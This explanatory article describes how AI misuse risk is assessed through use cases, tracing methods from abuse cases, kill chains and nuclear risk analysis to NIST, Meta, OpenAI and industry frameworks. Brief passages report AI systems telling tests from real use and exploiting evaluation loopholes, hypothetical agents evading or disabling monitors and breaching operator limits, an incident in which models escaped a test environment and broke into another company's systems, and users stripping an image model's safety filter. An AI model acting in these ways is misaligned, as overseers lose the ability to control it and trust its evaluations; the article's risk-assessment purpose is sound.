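# Assessing the misuse potential of AI capabilities through use-case analysis

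## What a misuse assessment asks and where its methods come from

Use-case analysis is a way of judging how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) capability is. The assessor describes a particular harm that someone might cause with an AI system, who that person is, and the steps they would have to complete, then tests whether the system makes those steps possible or easier. Developers and governments rely partly on such assessments to decide whether to release a model and with what precautions. Most of the method predates the models that assessors now apply it to and comes from software engineering, computer security and the safety analysis of nuclear reactors.

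### Dual use, capability, safeguard and misuse

"Dual use" has two senses. In export control, the term traditionally refers to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or for missiles. Writers on AI mostly use it more broadly, for any technology or finding that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the term this way, as does much life-science policy. An image generator that can produce sexual pictures of a real person without their consent is dual-use in this broader sense, even though it has no obvious military use.

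A capability is a kind of task that an AI system can perform, whatever the purpose. For example, finding flaws in software is a capability, and breaking into a hospital's network is one use of it. A safeguard is a measure that prevents harmful use or limits its effects, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or restricting who may open an account. Assessors consider capabilities separately from safeguards because safeguards can fail. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies a model with dangerous capabilities as a "dual-use foundation model" even when its developer ships it with protections. Such protections can be easy to remove. Anderljung and Hazell recount that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable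 its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Filters can also block harmless requests. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell exclude accidents and incompetent use from the term. They acknowledge that what counts as harmful depends on values, so they consider only cases that large parts of society would recognize as harmful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, similarly separate malicious use from malfunctions, which include unreliability and loss of control over a system, and from systemic risks such as labor market disruption.

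Suppose an AI agent can find and exploit flaws in software. If an extortionist uses it to attack a hospital, that is misuse. If the hospital's own security tester takes down a server with it by mistake, that is an accident. If the agent breaks into the hospital during an unrelated task, without anyone asking it to, the system has acted on its own. The capability is the same in all three cases, and the damage may be too, but each calls for a different inquiry. An assessor of misuse has to consider a person who wants the harm, has certain means, and will probably try something else if the first attempt fails.

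### Why assessors reason from particular uses

Unlike the developer of an online shop, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything it does, because the same model drafts contracts, writes code and answers questions about chemistry, and other firms build it into products that its developer never considered. Bengio and colleagues regard this spread across sectors as a reason why comprehensive testing before release is so difficult, and Anderljung and Hazell do not expect any assessment to be complete. NIST treats a model's size and the amount of its training data as useful but imprecise guides to its abilities.

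Misuse is also hard to assess because most skills that help an attacker also help other people. The ability to find vulnerabilities serves both intruders and the engineers who repair them, and a model that can write fraudulent e-mails may be good at recognizing them. Anderljung and Hazell even suggest that defenders could eventually become invulnerable to attacks on software, assuming that code without vulnerabilities is possible. That is a large assumption, and the same knowledge does not help both sides in every field. Knowing that a toxin exists, for example, does not protect anyone from it. Still, the overlap is wide enough that a high score on a test of vulnerability finding does not show whether the model will help intruders more than defenders. The overlap also means that bluntly restricting a capability may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse, a problem Anderljung and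 Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff".

The question "is this capability dangerous?" has no stable answer in general, but it becomes tractable once the assessor specifies a use. For example, a system that proposes toxic molecules leads to harm only if somebody can also produce and distribute the substance. Much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals and their precursors, with less attention to information about toxicity. Once the assessor has specified who the poisoner would be and what that person can obtain, they can ask which obstacles the AI system removes and which remain. A limitation of this approach is that an assessment covers only the uses that somebody thought to specify.

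### Origins in software engineering and computer security

In software engineering, a use case describes one complete way of using a system, such as a customer checking a bank balance at a cash machine. McDermott and Fox (1999) applied this idea to security in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*. They were concerned that programmers without security training were writing software that needed protection but could not follow the mathematical models that specialists used. They defined an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone with a stake in the system.

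The requirement of harm in an abuse case is strict. An interaction that only reveals a secret key to the wrong person does not qualify, because nobody has used the key to read a message or alter a record. It becomes an abuse case if it also includes posting the key on a public website.

McDermott and Fox also describe the abuser in more detail than a use case describes its user, and treat the abuser's resources (including time and helpers), skills and objectives as critical. Their worked example is a teaching laboratory that students reach over the internet to practice attacks and defenses. One abuser is a "Script Kiddie" who breaks into large numbers of systems to show off. Another is the "Nazgul", whose objectives include industrial espionage, terrorism and war. A student who copies a classmate's solution appears as a separate actor, Malicious Student, even though the same person is also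 an ordinary Student. Separating the two roles keeps the hostile one visible when the attacker is a legitimate user.

Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, put legitimate and hostile uses in a single diagram. Their misuse case is the inverse of a use case, a completed sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organization or a stakeholder. In their example of an online shop, a crook floods the system mostly through its normal functions, and they observe that many threats work like this. They therefore advise analysts to begin with the services that ordinary users want: "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". The advice transfers only partly to general-purpose AI, because nobody has a short list of a large language model's functions to turn into misuse cases, as analysts do for an online shop.

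Sindre and Opdahl also record the conditions a misuse case depends on, since breaking them would prevent the misuse. Later work in computer security set out such conditions in sequence. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defense company Lockheed Martin, adapted the "kill chain" of US military targeting doctrine to network intrusions. They divided an intrusion into seven phases, from research on the target to the theft or damage the intruder is after, and argued that the intruder must complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt.

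Their illustration follows one group through three attempts over seven months. In December, the defenders block the attack's delivery and discover that it carried an exploit new to them. In March, the group returns with the same exploit but uses new packaging and delivery methods that get past the earlier defenses. By June, the defenders have several layers of protection. At least one defense works each time, although the December and March attempts expose gaps in different parts of the chain.

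An AI system that greatly improves one step of an attack may change the risk of misuse little if another step remains a bottleneck, meaning a step that stops or delays most would-be attackers. But this holds only if each step is necessary. McDermott and Fox sometimes drew an abuse case as a tree in which several paths lead to the same kind of harm, and an attacker who finds one path closed may well take another.

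### Risk as a set of scenarios

An analyst with a list of abuse cases and their chains still has no measure of how much each case matters. An influential answer comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two consultants who wrote at a time of public controversy over nuclear power. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each scenario *s* receives a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole set of these triplets:

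*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence" and keep the two quantities separate. A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. For a longer list of scenarios, Kaplan and Garrick order them by severity and add up the probabilities starting from the worst. The resulting curve shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great.

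They also distinguish risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth carries little risk because the ship acts as a safeguard. Formally, a hazard is the list of scenarios and damages without their probabilities. By this standard, a test of what an AI model can do, together with an account of the damage that might follow, describes only a hazard. A claim about risk also needs a judgment of how likely the damage is, given the safeguards.

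Misuse assessments often concern events that have never occurred. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, so they can assign probabilities to one-time events. The probability then depends on what the person assigning it knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have seen no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

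The most serious objection Kaplan and Garrick discuss came from critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics argued that any list of scenarios is finite, so the danger lies in those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about risk analysis but reject it as an argument against reactors, because an analysis of any alternative, including doing nothing, would also be incomplete. They propose adding a category for everything not on the list and asking what probability to assign it. Analysts can always use as evidence the fact that nothing in that category has happened so far. This evidence is arguably weaker for AI misuse than for reactors, because attackers may deliberately look for scenarios the analysts missed, and each new model may make possible something its predecessors could not do.

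### The passage into AI

The early abuse cases mainly concerned harm to a computer system, its users and its owners. In AI misuse, the system is often the attacker's tool, and the victim is someone who has never used it. Brundage and colleagues drew attention to such uses in their 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and OpenAI listed several categories of potential misuse when it announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) cite both for examples in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, and use the software engineering terms "misuse case" and "abuse case" in their proposed guidance for AI developers. They recommend that developers identify misuse cases at every major stage of a system's life and revisit the list regularly, such as once a year. For each case, developers should note whether the adversary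 would be attacking the AI system or using it to attack someone else.

Barrett and colleagues count both accidental and malicious misuse because one exercise can uncover weaknesses of both kinds, and one protection may cover both. For example, software that accepts only inputs of a specified form stops both careless and hostile users. Counting both is sensible for finding flaws but less helpful for estimating how likely a harm is, because careless users do not recruit helpers or plan a second attempt. NIST's later draft limits misuse risk to deliberate harm.

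By 2026 the approach was well established among large developers. Bengio and colleagues describe threat modeling as a prominent method of identifying risks and cite its use at Meta and Anthropic. It is a structured process for mapping how AI-related risks may come about. They also say that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited.

In a misuse assessment, the assessor first defines the misuse case: who acts, what tasks they carry out, how the system helps and what harm results. The assessor then asks whether the system can do its part. If careful testing shows that it cannot, the assessor can set the case aside until a more capable model arrives. If it can, the assessor asks what the system adds to what the actor could already do with existing tools. Testing may not settle this last question. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards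 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The next questions are how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, which Kaplan and Garrick denote *p* and *x*. The last question is who has checked the answers. Outside review matters partly because developers' own tests have become less reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

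## What a misuse case contains

A misuse case describes one way of causing harm with an AI system, in enough detail for an assessor to judge whether it could succeed. NIST calls such a description a "threat profile" in its draft guideline and asks developers to identify the actors who may misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's capabilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself.

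Suppose the threat actor is a criminal group that runs online investment scams and has staff, money and experience. Its tasks include opening accounts that look genuine, finding victims, winning their trust over weeks of messages, and moving the money where it can't be recovered. A chatbot that only writes text is highly relevant to the messages but is little help in getting money past a bank's controls, while an AI agent that can operate accounts may be relevant to both. The harm is what the victims lose. When a new model comes out, the actor and the harm may stay the same, but the assessor has to judge the model's relevance to each task again.

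The glossary of the same draft has a slightly different list: the malicious task the actor might accomplish with the model, the actor, the ways of using the model for that task, and the mechanism by which harm could follow. An assessor who followed the glossary could record only the steps that involve the model. In the scam example, the record would then include the messages and the losses but not the bank. NIST warns that harm to public safety often depends on a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. The version with the full task chain is therefore safer to use. Adding the glossary's "mechanism" to it is still helpful, because the assessor then has to explain how the completed tasks produce the harm.

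The definition comes from a voluntary NIST guideline that does not appear to be finished. NIST revised its July 2024 text after comments from more than 70 experts and invited comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, according to its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the agency as still processing those comments in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. NIST has meanwhile begun work on related guidance, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the agency now prefers.

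### Capabilities, categories, incidents and ordinary uses

A capability is only one part of a misuse case, because it involves no particular actor and no harm. Published lists of capabilities sometimes include hostile uses. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, includes "scaled spear-phishing" among its examples of enabling capabilities. Spear-phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to their recipients, is already a hostile use. The underlying capability is writing personalized messages in bulk, which a charity could use to thank its donors.

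A risk category, such as "cybersecurity" or "chemical and biological", can cover many misuse cases. Nobody can test a category directly, because the people, tasks and harms in it have too little in common.

An incident has already happened, whereas a misuse case may describe an event that never occurs. Incidents also have more varied causes. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) applies the term to attacks on AI systems and to harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a narrower "control incident", in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an adversary, takes significant actions that breach the operator's limits or controls. No misuse case describes a control incident, because it has no threat actor.

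An ordinary use case and a misuse case can involve the same exchange with the system, as Sindre and Opdahl saw with the crook in their online shop example, but the two cases end at different points. A use case for a translation tool ends when the user has the translated text, while a misuse case continues until the scammer has sent that text to someone and the victim has paid.

NIST's main text concerns deliberate misuse, but its appendix on chemical and biological risks suggests that organizations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. Such harm falls outside the concept of a misuse case. A careless researcher fits a threat profile badly, and the task chain follows a plan only to its success, while an accident begins when a plan fails. An assessor looking for misuse can therefore easily miss accidents, and vice versa.

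### From forecast to risk assessment

NIST wants developers to write threat profiles before they train a model, and it divides this work into three practices.

In Practice 1.1, developers forecast what the model will be able to do by surveying "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities. NIST recommends giving priority to models that many people have used and studied, and collecting evidence on how often people misuse them, how much they help with harmful or dual-use tasks, and how well their safeguards work. Much weaker or stronger models can also be informative. For example, if a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, the developer should give priority to measuring that risk in the new one. Outside experts may also experiment with unfinished versions of the model. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger precautions, NIST suggests testing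 it more often during development and planning additional safeguards. However, surveying proxy models depends on new models resembling old ones, because there is no record of misuse for a capability that no deployed model has.

In Practice 1.2, developers write the profiles. They use real data, case studies or expert opinion to fill in the four elements and to find gaps in the list. They record how they selected the profiles, why they judged the coverage adequate, and how they will add new profiles. NIST lets developers decide what coverage is adequate.

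In Practice 1.3, developers estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm for each profile, the two quantities that Kaplan and Garrick attach to a scenario. They consider how many malicious actors there may be, how willing they are, what physical and social barriers they face, and what the model adds to the tools already available (its marginal risk). A profile can therefore be complete and still describe something very unlikely. NIST also proposes that developers compare their past assessments with the actual effects of earlier models, which is one of the few ways to find out whether the assessments are any good.

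When developers later test the model, NIST asks them to document which tasks they used to evaluate each profile, so that readers can trace a test result to the harm it concerns.

The chemical and biological appendix separates technical barriers, such as missing expertise, from operational ones, such as access to equipment, and motivational ones, such as the belief that an attack is too difficult to attempt. A model that makes a complex process look manageable may weaken motivational barriers without helping with any specific task. An assessor who checks the model's relevance to each task in the chain would miss this effect, even though it could increase the number of people who attempt an attack.

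### Other descriptions of the path to harm

Anderljung and Hazell divide the path into larger stages. In their "Misuse Chain", an actor acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse leads to harm, and society responds. The chain is meant to show where someone could intervene, so it gives non-AI capabilities as much weight as AI ones. For instance, an influence campaign on social media needs both persuasive text and accounts that look authentic. A platform could obstruct the campaign by verifying identities or charging a small subscription fee, without any change to the model.

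The chain also continues past the harm, where NIST's profile stops. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an early intervention can make a later one more effective. For example, if a provider can trace generated text back to the user when police present a warrant, the misuse may still happen, but the user is easier to punish and others may be deterred. However, they leave the actor's skills and resources out of the chain and treat the misuse as a single stage, so the chain is detailed enough to decide where a safeguard could go but not what to test.

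Meta works backward from harm, first identifying catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, subject to four criteria that include plausibility and scale. It then looks for "threat scenarios", causal pathways that may be sufficient to bring each outcome about. For each scenario, it identifies the enabling capabilities and designs evaluations to test whether a model could contribute substantially. Meta uses this order because it considers outcomes more stable than the capabilities of any given model. A developer who starts from capabilities, as NIST proposes, has to reconsider the list with each new model and may include abilities that lead to no serious harm. But starting from catastrophes excludes many kinds of misuse. For example, NIST lists sexual images of real people made without their consent as a current misuse, but they would not qualify as a large-scale, devastating outcome.

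Meta's published scenarios cover NIST's four elements unevenly. The scenarios for chemical and biological weapons specify actors, such as small cells with low or moderate skill or well-resourced groups with high skill. The cyberattack scenarios describe the attack but not the attacker, and most compare the attack's cost or speed with what is feasible without advanced AI. Meta says it distinguishes between high-skill and low-skill actors in its scenarios, so the missing details may exist in internal versions. It is withholding the full steps while it considers how to balance transparency with security. Meta also uses the term "threat scenario" for loss of control, where an AI system evades or disables its monitors for its own objectives, but those scenarios are not misuse cases because no person intends the harm.

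The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives more detailed advice for cyberattacks. It too recommends starting with the most severe outcomes, which companies can identify through surveys, workshops or past attacks such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm. Companies should then write scenarios that specify the threat actor, the vulnerabilities and techniques involved, the stages of the kill chain and the estimated impact. They should also state their assumptions, including which vulnerabilities are in scope and what tools, skills and resources an attack requires.

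These assumptions are the Forum's most useful addition to NIST's list. A profile that specifies only "a novice breaks into a company" omits how well the company defends itself, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The Forum's list of what a scenario specifies does not include the model's role. Companies work that out in a separate step, in which they look for the bottlenecks where AI assistance would matter most. An assessor who describes the attack first is less likely to shape it around what the model does well, but the company may end up with a detailed attack scenario in which AI hardly matters.

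### One capability, two threat actors

NIST gives a short example of why a capability and a misuse case are different things. A criminal organization and a nation state might use automated vulnerability discovery, the ability to find flaws in software without human help, in different ways, and NIST counts these as distinct threat profiles. It does not write the profiles out, but in general terms they could look like this:

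| Element | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Wants money soon; may have few specialists | Wants secrets or a means of sabotage; employs specialists and can wait |
| Task chain | Find a flaw in common software, enter any organization that uses it, extort a payment, move the money | Find a flaw in a chosen target's software, enter, remain unnoticed, collect information |
| Relevance of the model | May stand in for specialists the group cannot hire | May speed up work that the state's specialists already do |
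| Harm | Financial loss and interrupted services for many victims | Lost secrets or damaged infrastructure at a few important targets |

Both profiles require testing whether the model can find flaws, but the other tests differ. Remaining unnoticed for months matters a great deal to a spy but much less to an extortionist, who will announce the intrusion anyway. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at avoiding detection could therefore be a serious concern for extortion and a modest one for espionage.

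The labels "criminal" and "state" miss differences that matter. A rich and experienced gang may resemble an intelligence service more than it resembles a lone extortionist. In its chemical and biological appendix, NIST describes actors by their scientific experience, their available time, their ability to obtain materials, and their ability to access AI models and use them well. NIST's example implies that a different actor needs a separate profile only when the change alters the tasks, the model's role or the harm, because otherwise the assessor has nothing new to test.

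Assessors are more likely to neglect the state's profile. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

### Narrow and broad cases

An assessor also has to decide how much detail a case should contain. A broad case covers many possible events, but people discussing it may have different events in mind. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. That figure would not help a developer decide whether to release a model, because it covers both a poisoning that injures a few people and the destruction of a city.

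Righetti's own study is very narrow by comparison. Righetti sets out a grid of biological misuse with five types of actor, five types of agent, four ways of obtaining the agent and four routes to harm. That gives 400 combinations, though many would make little sense. The study examines one small part of this grid, which Righetti calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". Righetti says the scope is deliberately limited to allow more depth and rigor.

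Righetti defines a lone wolf as an individual or a group of up to five people who are not acting under the direction of a state or terrorist organization, and an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths caused by a transmissible pathogen within three years. In Righetti's historical examples, Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", counts as a lone wolf, but the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo does not, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. COVID-19 counts as an epidemic, but the anthrax letters of 2001 do not. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, as nothing fundamental changes when a sixth conspirator joins, but they mean that everyone who estimates the risk is estimating the same thing.

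Once the event was defined, Righetti could divide it into stages, build a numerical model and ask outside reviewers for their own estimates. All the forecasts remained highly uncertain. A narrow definition can help experts discuss the same event, but they may still disagree widely about how likely it is.

A narrow misuse case leaves out other risks. Righetti's study concentrates on AI spreading existing skills to more people and pays less attention to what AI might add to the abilities of the most skilled. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk, and says that state programs and other kinds of attack require separate analysis. A finding of low risk from lone wolves would not have shown that any of these other risks were low. The danger of false reassurance grows when a developer tests one narrow case and then reports on "biological risk"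 as a whole.

Some details of a misuse case affect the assessment far more than others. The Frontier Model Forum records an earlier wording of one of Meta's cyber outcomes, in which an attacker compromises a corporate-scale network protected by best practices, such as fully updated software. In the second version of its framework, Meta instead describes a target whose security is typical for its class. Many organizations fall short of best practice, so a model could succeed in the newer scenario and fail in the older one. The company's name or country would rarely matter as much. It is therefore reasonable to be exact about the attacker's means, the target's defenses and the scale of the harm, and to leave open details that would not change the assessment's result.

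The right amount of detail also depends on the model. NIST considers detailed chemical and biological profiles necessary mainly when a model may extend what malicious actors can do. For other models, a comparison with existing ones is usually enough. This saves scarce expert time but relies on the forecast from Practice 1.1. If that forecast underestimates the model's capabilities, nobody writes the detailed profile that would have exposed the mistake.

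Detailed cases are also harder to publish, because a precise account of how an attack would succeed is an information hazard that may help someone carry it out. NIST suggests that developers can usefully share their general framework and broad categories of actors, but should think carefully before releasing detailed scenarios, estimates for specific ones or newly discovered pathways. As a result, outsiders often see a broader case than the one the developer tested, and they cannot easily tell whether the tests fit it. Righetti's definitions offer a partial remedy. They specify thresholds for the size of the group and the scale of the harm, with historical examples on either side, and a developer could publish similar thresholds without describing how an attack would work.

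## How misuse cases are chosen and checked against real misuse

Assessors can write detailed cases for only a few of the harmful uses of a general-purpose model. To guard against a bad choice, they can select cases by stated criteria and later compare those cases with what people actually did.

### Where candidate cases come from

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) set out a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system. Its last stage is observed use, but the assessor needs a list of possible misuses before starting. To build the list, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts in different fields, studying past misuse of related technologies, working down from a taxonomy of risks to specific applications, including misuses that concern policymakers, and looking for weak points in high-risk systems.

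These sources have different limitations. A workshop of virologists will probably produce detailed biological cases but few about fraud. Experts may also assume that an adversary would act as they would in the same position, a bias that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. Past incidents show what people are willing to attempt, but only with the tools they had at the time. A taxonomy can reveal neglected areas, but its headings are usually too broad to test.

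Publicity can influence which misuses policymakers worry about. Goldstein and Sastry recount a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned a chatbot about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The resulting paper drew attention from policymakers and the media, although it had not checked whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. But elected policymakers, unlike a company's safety team, answer to the people who would suffer the harm.

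Using several of these sources together makes sense, but no combination guarantees a complete list. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that can imitate voices and operate a radio. Unless someone asks whether it could intrude on air traffic control, nobody will test whether pilots would believe it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Assessors then have to shorten the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models, gives five criteria for this, which draw partly on Meta's. OpenAI applies them to areas of capability, such as cybersecurity, but an area passes only if OpenAI can describe at least one way it could lead to severe harm. If an area meets all five criteria, OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category", measures that capability in each deployment the framework covers, and prepares safeguards.

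| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Fears without an account of how the harm would come about |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Harms that no available test follows closely |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Most fraud, harassment and ordinary cybercrime |
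| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost, or with that kind of actor, using existing tools without frontier AI | Harms that AI only repeats |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can repair | Gradual harms that society can notice and correct |

The "net new" criterion could cover old kinds of harm. For example, a deceptive e-mail campaign that once needed a large staff could count as new if one person can now run it. OpenAI also gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline, so a harm could still count as new even if a competitor's model also makes it possible.

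The "measurable" criterion can exclude very serious harms. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. They are now a "Research Category", a label for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities.

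Persuasion is a harder case because it comes close to meeting several of the criteria. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of the framework but removed it from the second, without making it even a Research Category. Mass manipulation could lead to severe harm, for example through a campaign that incites large-scale violence. Researchers can measure whether a message changes people's minds, and Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which GPT-4 persuaded people in debate as well as humans did. But many steps separate a changed opinion from thousands of deaths, so such a test may not track the harm closely enough. Propaganda is also old, though cheap propaganda tailored to each reader might count as net new. Its damage usually builds up slowly, which gives journalists, courts and platforms time to respond.

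OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit the criteria and refers to its definition of severe harm, but it does not go through the criteria one by one. It also argues that many of the problems need a society-wide response. OpenAI still prohibits using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations, which are organized attempts to sway public opinion by deception. However, it no longer sets a level of measured persuasion capability at which it commits to having safeguards in place before release.

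Persuasion has since reappeared as "harmful manipulation", a risk category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in the older framework. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing before it. The company therefore has two different lists of risks, and they differ at least partly because of legal requirements.

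### Harms that nobody can name or measure

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that someone can name and measure. He thinks that defending only against actions someone can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially against AI systems that act autonomously. He accepts giving nuclear weapons lower priority but disagrees with removing persuasion. He thinks the harm from a very persuasive system could be irreversible because the people it had persuaded would not want to reverse it.

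Mowshowitz agrees that if society can deal with a harm after it begins, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework, even though he blames this criterion for the removal of persuasion. He objects that OpenAI judges persuasion by its present, fairly mundane forms. The first version of the framework described a much more extreme form, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and society could hardly count on correcting that afterward.

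He also regrets that the framework no longer treats "unknown unknowns" as a separate risk category, as its first version did. Kaplan and Garrick similarly wanted a single category for all scenarios missing from the list. OpenAI now has to revise the framework when an unknown danger becomes known.

If a worry comes with no pathway to harm and no test, engineers do not know what safeguard to build or how to tell whether it works. OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards starts with the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and then decides how to measure their effectiveness. An entry marked "unknown" cannot go through that procedure. OpenAI also undertakes to review its tracked categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant, and it can promote a Research Category to a tracked one.

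The reply is stronger for testing than for release, because a developer can take precautions at release against misuse it has not imagined. For example, it can limit a new model to a small group of users at first or keep records that a later investigation could use. Revision also works best for harms that give some warning. OpenAI's fifth criterion gives priority to sudden or irreversible harms, and a developer may get no clear sign that the list has missed one of these until the disaster happens.

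Cases built around a human attacker also do not cover a system that acts on its own. OpenAI's models did so when they escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* discusses the incident, which was disclosed in July 2026.

### Application, actor and frequency

Once a model is in use, assessors can compare their list of misuse cases with how people actually use it. Goldstein and Sastry propose three questions: what people use the system for, who they are, and how often they do it. Suppose the assessors feared that terrorists would ask a language model to help them design a chemical weapon. They might find that terrorists instead use it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack, which calls for different safeguards. Or they might find that the people asking about chemistry work for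 a state with little expertise, in which case diplomatic pressure could help. One person who asks once also presents a different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely and follow up with practical questions.

Security analysts have wrongly predicted misuse before. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. According to Goldstein and Sastry, that did not happen. The threat came instead from criminals who used encryption to avoid detection, including people involved with child sexual abuse material. The analysts were right that public encryption would help somebody do harm, but they were wrong about who would use it and how, so precautions against Soviet intruders would have done little to stop these criminals.

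Evidence of real misuse comes mainly from AI providers, outside investigators and incident databases. A provider can examine what users ask and what the model answers, so it may notice an operation while its organizers are still preparing it. This monitoring intrudes on ordinary users' privacy, but providers can reduce the intrusion by focusing on certain kinds of account or certain times, such as around an election. When Goldstein and Sastry were writing, no third party verified that companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

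Outside investigators are especially important for models that anyone can download, because those models can run where no provider sees them. Investigators search public records, follow criminal forums, study leaked messages and interview people. Goldstein and Sastry mention a CNN report which revealed that workers in Ghana employed to spread disinformation used phones and shared a rent-free apartment. Technical analysis alone would probably have missed these details. Evidence from investigators and evidence from providers can also support each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project led the company to an account behind a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

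Incident databases collect many cases in a common format so people can compare them. Aviation and medicine have long had such databases, which often include near misses and events that caused no harm. Goldstein and Sastry think similar records of AI misuse could be useful, with uniform categories, paid staff and anonymous reporting to a trusted third party. The comparison has limits because the existing databases mostly cover accidents. A pilot's report of a near collision may prevent another, but a fraudster has no reason to report a failed fraud.

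### What the 2026 threat reports found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on the misuse they detect. Their 2026 reports match the cases chosen beforehand most closely in computer intrusion. OpenAI's framework covers models that remove the bottlenecks limiting the scale of cyberattacks, and attackers have begun to use AI in this way. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series from the company's threat intelligence group, described attackers becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The May edition reported a move toward "industrial-scale" use. Also in May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attack tool that Google believed someone had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a wide-scale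 attack. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, show a similar change. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic sees more danger in AI's help across the whole kill chain than in its ability to write exploits, which many commentators focus on.

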